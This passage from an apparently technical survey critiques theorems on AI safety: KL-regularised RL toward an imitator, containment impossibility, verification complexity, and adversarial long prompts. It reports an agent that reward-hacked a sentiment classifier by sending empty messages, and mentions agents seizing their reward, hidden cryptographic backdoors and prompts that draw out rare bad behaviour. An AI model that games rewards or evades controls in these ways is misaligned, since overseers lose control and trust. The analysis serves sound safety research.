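A KL penalty toward an imitator can fail during that further training. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty and the imitator's training measure divergence in opposite directions. Training keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, while the penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$. Suppose an imitator does something 1.3% of the time that the human would never do. This adds only about 0.013 nats (units of KL divergence using natural logarithms) to the first divergence. A policy that does the same thing every time has a divergence of $\log(1/0.013)$, or about 4.3 nats, from the imitator. Its divergence from the human is infinite, so a penalty toward the human would completely exclude the action, while a penalty toward an accurate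 imitator can still allow it.

Their theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. Take any program that models the human, and let $E$ be some event that has never happened. Now change the program so that it behaves as before until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts that the human will follow a policy with nearly maximal reward. The extra code has a length of

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

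bits. The terms are the description lengths of the reward function $U$, the event $E$, and a number built from the target reward $v$ and the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant $d$ covers a search procedure and a few other instructions. The changed program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the original, and the data can't separate the two before $E$ happens. When it does, the imitator therefore gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to the high-reward policy. An agent can switch to that policy for a total of at most $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence, however long it then runs.

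The amount of human data doesn't appear in this bound. More data make new events rarer and so raise $K(E)$, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. This is an asymptotic result about an uncomputable predictor, and for a finite system the size of $\Delta$ matters. If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the switch can use up to 693 nats. A total limit of 20 nats allows for only about 29 bits of extra code, so the theorem doesn't show that such a limit is unsafe. But if an allowance of 0.01 nats per token accumulates over the agent's lifetime, it reaches 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens. The policy is also harmful only if near-maximal reward requires harmful actions, as it might if the agent could seize control of its own reward.

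To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model released without fine-tuning for conversation. The agent played a teacher, and the base model played a student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. They ran four experiments at 10 nats and three at 20, and discarded one 10-nat agent that had learned too little.

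With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish this pattern, then used almost none to continue it because the base model assigned high probability to more empty messages. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it produced the same pattern only part of the time. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the budget per token was smaller.

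With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do what the base model does in only one out of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent exploited behavior to which the imitator assigns a higher probability than it has among humans. But this is a guess about the training data. The experiment shows that a fairly tight total budget can fail to prevent simple, unwanted behavior. They acknowledge that it doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal for the reward, and Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian.

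Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A 1% limit on it would let an agent assign up to 1% probability to an action the human would never take, even if the base policy copied the human perfectly. A finite KL budget forbids this when the base policy gives the action zero probability.

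Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the base policy instead. If the true model is always among those it considers, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the human by the same amount. However, the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and staying close to human behavior could limit how far it can surpass people. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks might be a first step, but where catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

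## Undecidability and impossibility theorems applied to trained systems

Researchers usually cite convergence theorems as assurance that a method will work. They also use theorems from computability and complexity theory to argue that no method can make advanced AI safe. Such a theorem rules something out for a real system only if the system meets the theorem's premises and the result still holds when developers accept a small probability of failure.

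### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a program $H$ could do this. We could then write a program $D$ that reads the text of a program $p$ and uses $H$ to predict whether $p$ stops when given its own text. If $H$ predicts that $p$ stops, $D$ runs forever, and otherwise $D$ stops. Given its own text, $D$ stops exactly when $H$ predicts that it won't, so $H$ is wrong about $D$. The question of whether a given program stops on a given input is called the halting problem. Yes-or-no questions like this one, which no program answers correctly in every case, are called undecidable.

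In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Under Rice's theorem, all such properties are undecidable. "Never gives harmful instructions" is one of them, if somebody can define harmful instructions precisely. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. For example, a program can easily check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

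### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies these results to a machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper calls the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program $R$, given the state of the world $D$, would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy therefore has to compute a function $\text{Harm}(R,D)$.

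The proof then uses a program that runs an arbitrary machine $T$ on an input $I$ and then does something harmful. This program harms people if and only if $T$ stops on $I$, so a procedure that computed Harm for every program would solve the halting problem. The paper applies this result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any other program and that its language includes a harmful operation.

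The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. The definition requires a controller that never allows a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A controller that allows only programs with a proof of harmlessness would prevent all harm of the kind its proofs cover, but it would also block some harmless programs. A controller also doesn't need to predict everything in advance. For the program in the proof, a monitor could let $T$ run indefinitely and block the harmful operation if the program ever reaches it. With a real system, the monitor would have to recognize a harmful action when it occurs, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to halting.

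The abstract of the 2016 preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues) described containment as impossible in principle. The 2021 version limited this claim to total containment and added that approximate solutions might, at best, leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. By the paper's own account, the impossibility result therefore applies only to a controller that must never be wrong.

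### All programs and one program

Undecidability means that every checking procedure fails on some program, though another procedure may succeed on that program. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise state their result as the absence of a single algorithm that works in every case.

A problem that no program can solve in general can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a machine with $n$ states that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before it stops, and no program can identify the busy beavers for every $n$. The best five-state machine known, found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them and produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping. Some six-state machines look much harder,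 and for at least one, predicting whether it stops amounts to an unsolved problem in number theory. A particular program can be very hard to analyze, but the undecidability theorem doesn't identify which programs are.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) infers from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. This conclusion is too strong. No procedure can predict everything a Python interpreter does, because it can run any program, but we can still predict that it will print 4 when given `print(2 + 2)`.

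### Machines that halt and the cost of checking them

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025) reply that developers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, a program can test all $2^L$ inputs, so any property that a program can check on each output is decidable.

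Consider a deterministic network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input of 1,000 tokens. It has

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

possible inputs. At $10^{18}$ inputs per second, a program would need 3.6 days to test every input of five tokens and about 500 years for those of six. It would never get through a noticeable fraction of the inputs of 1,000 tokens. The network's properties are decidable, then, but not by any enumeration that people could carry out. The obstacle is cost, which undecidability doesn't measure.

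We can prove some properties of a network without testing it on any inputs. For example, if the developer fixes the last step of the computation so that one forbidden token always has probability zero, the network never produces that token on any of its $10^{4699}$ inputs.

Melo and colleagues recommend this approach in general, building systems from parts with proven properties. In one of their designs, a judge program examines every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the system satisfies the judge on every input. A program can recognize a forbidden token much more easily than a harmful plan, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

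An agent that keeps calling a network until the network gives a stop signal may run forever, which can make the agent's properties undecidable. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes them decidable again, though decidable properties aren't necessarily good ones.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed finite system, though it may be impractical. He argues that an AI able to rewrite itself needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures. But a developer approving an update only needs to check that update.

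His second theorem is about self-modification. If a modification rule makes some safe programs unsafe and meets a few other conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification preserves its safety status. He infers that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behavior eventually stops changing.

A small example shows that this inference fails. Call a program safe if it answers every question with some number. If a program's answer to question 0 is even, the modification rule adds 2 to all its answers. If that answer is odd, the rule turns the program into one that never answers. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. Yet a program that answers 0 to everything becomes one that answers 2, then 4, and so on, so we can see that it stays safe forever even though it never stops changing. The theorem rules out a test that works for all programs,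 but developers can choose a program and a rule that they know how to analyze.

### Safe networks with measure zero

Other impossibility arguments are geometric. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that the robustly safe parameter settings of a common type of network have measure zero, so a random choice of parameters has probability zero of being among them. In the proof sketch, Yao starts from the thin boundary between safe and unsafe settings and argues that a small change can always move a network across it.

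This is true of networks on the boundary but not of those some distance inside it. Suppose a network computes $wx$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1, and only outputs above 1 are harmful. Every $w$ between 0 and 1 is then safe, and these values form an interval of positive length. More generally, if the inputs are bounded and every output is safe by some margin, sufficiently similar networks are also safe, so the safe region has positive volume.

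A set's having measure zero would also be poor evidence that training can't reach it. Computers store each parameter with finitely many bits, so the settings they can store form a finite set, which also has measure zero. Yao's further claim that a generic training path almost never meets such a thin set doesn't cover gradient descent, which doesn't follow a generic path. For example, the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$ has its minimum at a single point, and gradient descent starting at distance 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 gets within a millionth of that point in 62 steps.

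The result also no longer holds if we allow a small probability of harm. In the paper's simulation of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%, or about one in 269) had a hazard probability below 0.01. At that rate, even random search would find one within a few hundred tries, although the paper presents the figure as evidence that safe policies are extremely rare.

Another theorem in the paper states that a learned policy's risk can't fall to zero, but its PAC-Bayes argument doesn't establish this. If safe policies have measure zero under the prior, a posterior concentrated on them has infinite KL divergence from the prior. PAC-Bayes gives only an upper bound on the risk, so an infinite divergence makes the bound vacuous, and the actual risk could still be zero.

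### Verification in the worst case

*The Alignment Trap* has a firmer basis for its claim about verification, because checking that a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. One bad input proves a policy unsafe, but no known method quickly confirms safety in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This result is also asymptotic, since it describes how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with their size. It doesn't give the time needed to check a particular network, which may be much easier than the hardest cases.

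Yao extends the result to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, but only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the lowest possible non-zero error rate. If all $m$-bit inputs are equally likely, that rate is $2^{-m}$, or about $8\times10^{-31}$ for 100 bits. A policy with a lower error rate makes no errors, so only a perfect policy can meet this tolerance.

With a larger tolerance, random tests can distinguish a perfect policy from one that errs too often. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, 6.9 million tests give 99.9% confidence. The paper contends that a requirement of $10^{-9}$ falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the upper limit of that range shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. If the limit is $2^{-m}$, a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ is already above it at 30 bits, and the gap is wider for more complex systems.

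A better argument in the paper is that random tests are the wrong standard for a capable system that looks for edge cases itself, especially if one failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to care about worst cases. The paper also describes a policy whose harmful behavior is hidden behind a cryptographic key, so no efficient check can find it. Such policies can exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, which matters if someone may have tampered with a model, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

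### Counting bends as catastrophes

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims that any useful network is close to a catastrophic failure almost everywhere. Yao starts from the premise that almost every smooth function has a dense set of catastrophic points, and attributes this to a theorem by Hassler Whitney. Yao then argues that a complex enough network can approximate any such function, so useful networks have these points too.

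Whitney's classical result doesn't support the premise, because the singular points of a typical smooth map from a plane to a plane lie along curves, and most of the plane has none. A singular point also needn't be dangerous, since the top of a smooth hill is one. The last step confuses what a class of functions can do with what each member does. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, but the polynomial $2x$ has no sudden jumps.

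For networks built from linear pieces, the paper counts every input near a boundary between pieces as catastrophic, although only the slope changes there and the output doesn't jump. The formula for the density of catastrophes depends on the number of neurons, not on what they compute. For example, a large network whose final weights are all zero always outputs zero, yet nearly all of its inputs would count as catastrophic under the formula.

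In a two-dimensional example, the paper calculates that the largest safe network has a complexity of $2.8\times10^{-5}$, measured in neurons or parameters. The formula describes the limit of infinite complexity, so it isn't valid for a small fraction of one neuron. It is also wrong for larger networks, such as a single layer of 100 neurons, which draws at most 100 straight boundaries across a disk of radius 1. At most 0.013% of the disk lies within a distance of $10^{-6}$ from a boundary, but the formula gives almost 100%.

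Yao acknowledges that random inputs are unlikely to trigger a catastrophe in practice, so the claim no longer holds if we tolerate rare errors on ordinary inputs. Yao also points to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. These are a serious problem, but the evidence for them comes from experiments on trained networks rather than from the theorem.

### Rare behavior and long prompts

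A small tolerance offers less protection if an adversary chooses the inputs. Yotam Wolf and colleagues argued in 2023 that a sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behavior a language model exhibits with non-zero probability. Großmann (2026) cites this result in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, but qualifies it as holding within Wolf and colleagues' framework.

The framework treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. When a user writes text typical of the ill-behaved component, each sentence shifts weight toward it by Bayes' rule. A language model assigns probabilities to whole texts, and the update follows from conditioning those probabilities on the prompt, so training doesn't have to be Bayesian.

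Suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence from the adversary multiplies its odds by $e$. After 19 sentences its weight is over 99%. If training reduces the initial weight by another factor of a million, the adversary needs only 14 more sentences. The result therefore still applies when bad behavior is initially rare, because the number of sentences needed grows only logarithmically as the initial weight shrinks.

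However, this argument assumes that each sentence multiplies the odds by $e$. If each sentence raises the odds by only 0.1%, the adversary needs about 18,400 sentences, which may not fit in the model's input. The argument also requires the two components to remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer, and it doesn't apply to a behavior with probability zero, such as producing the masked token.

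### Lower bounds with numbers

Some lower bounds hold at a stated tolerance, so developers can calculate when they matter. *The Alignment Trap* includes a simple one. A learner needs about three million independent cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster. This bound applies only to direct experience, and a system can also learn from simulations, written descriptions or related accidents.

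Online learning theory gives lower bounds on the number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make. Suppose a system has to learn the highest dose that a patient tolerates, out of $2^{30}$ possible values. It predicts whether the patient tolerates each dose it is asked about, then finds out whether it was right. An adversary who chooses the doses can force 30 mistakes, and a learner that always predicts from the midpoint of the remaining range never makes more. If the highest tolerated dose can be any real number, the adversary can force mistakes forever. But if the doses are independent draws from a fixed source, 691 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% probability. The unlimited number of mistakes therefore depends on the adversary, and tolerating a 1% error rate doesn't help against one.

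Nayebi's lower bound on communication also allows for approximate agreement. For some objectives and starting beliefs, $N$ agents who must agree on $M$ objectives to within $\varepsilon$ have to exchange a number of bits that grows like

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

With a constant of 1, ten agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the bound is about 660,000 bits. At 40 bits per second, roughly the information rate of speech, the exchange takes less than five hours. With a trillion objectives, it takes about half a million years. Loosening the tolerance helps little because the tolerance appears only inside the logarithm, so the practical remedy is to shorten the list of objectives. The bound may be far too pessimistic for objectives that are closely related.

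Großmann argues, more narrowly than his paper's title suggests, that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment conditions. He accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He cites proofs that checking even simple properties is NP-complete for common neural networks and EXPSPACE-complete, a much harder class, for a simplified kind of transformer. He describes these as worst-case results that don't make every system hard to verify.

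He argues that near-perfect alignment would not be good enough, because rare failures add up over many uses and a failure that spreads to other systems can do more damage. The strength of this argument depends on the failure rate, the number of uses and the damage from each failure, all of which developers can try to estimate. The argument doesn't rely on undecidability or worst-case complexity.
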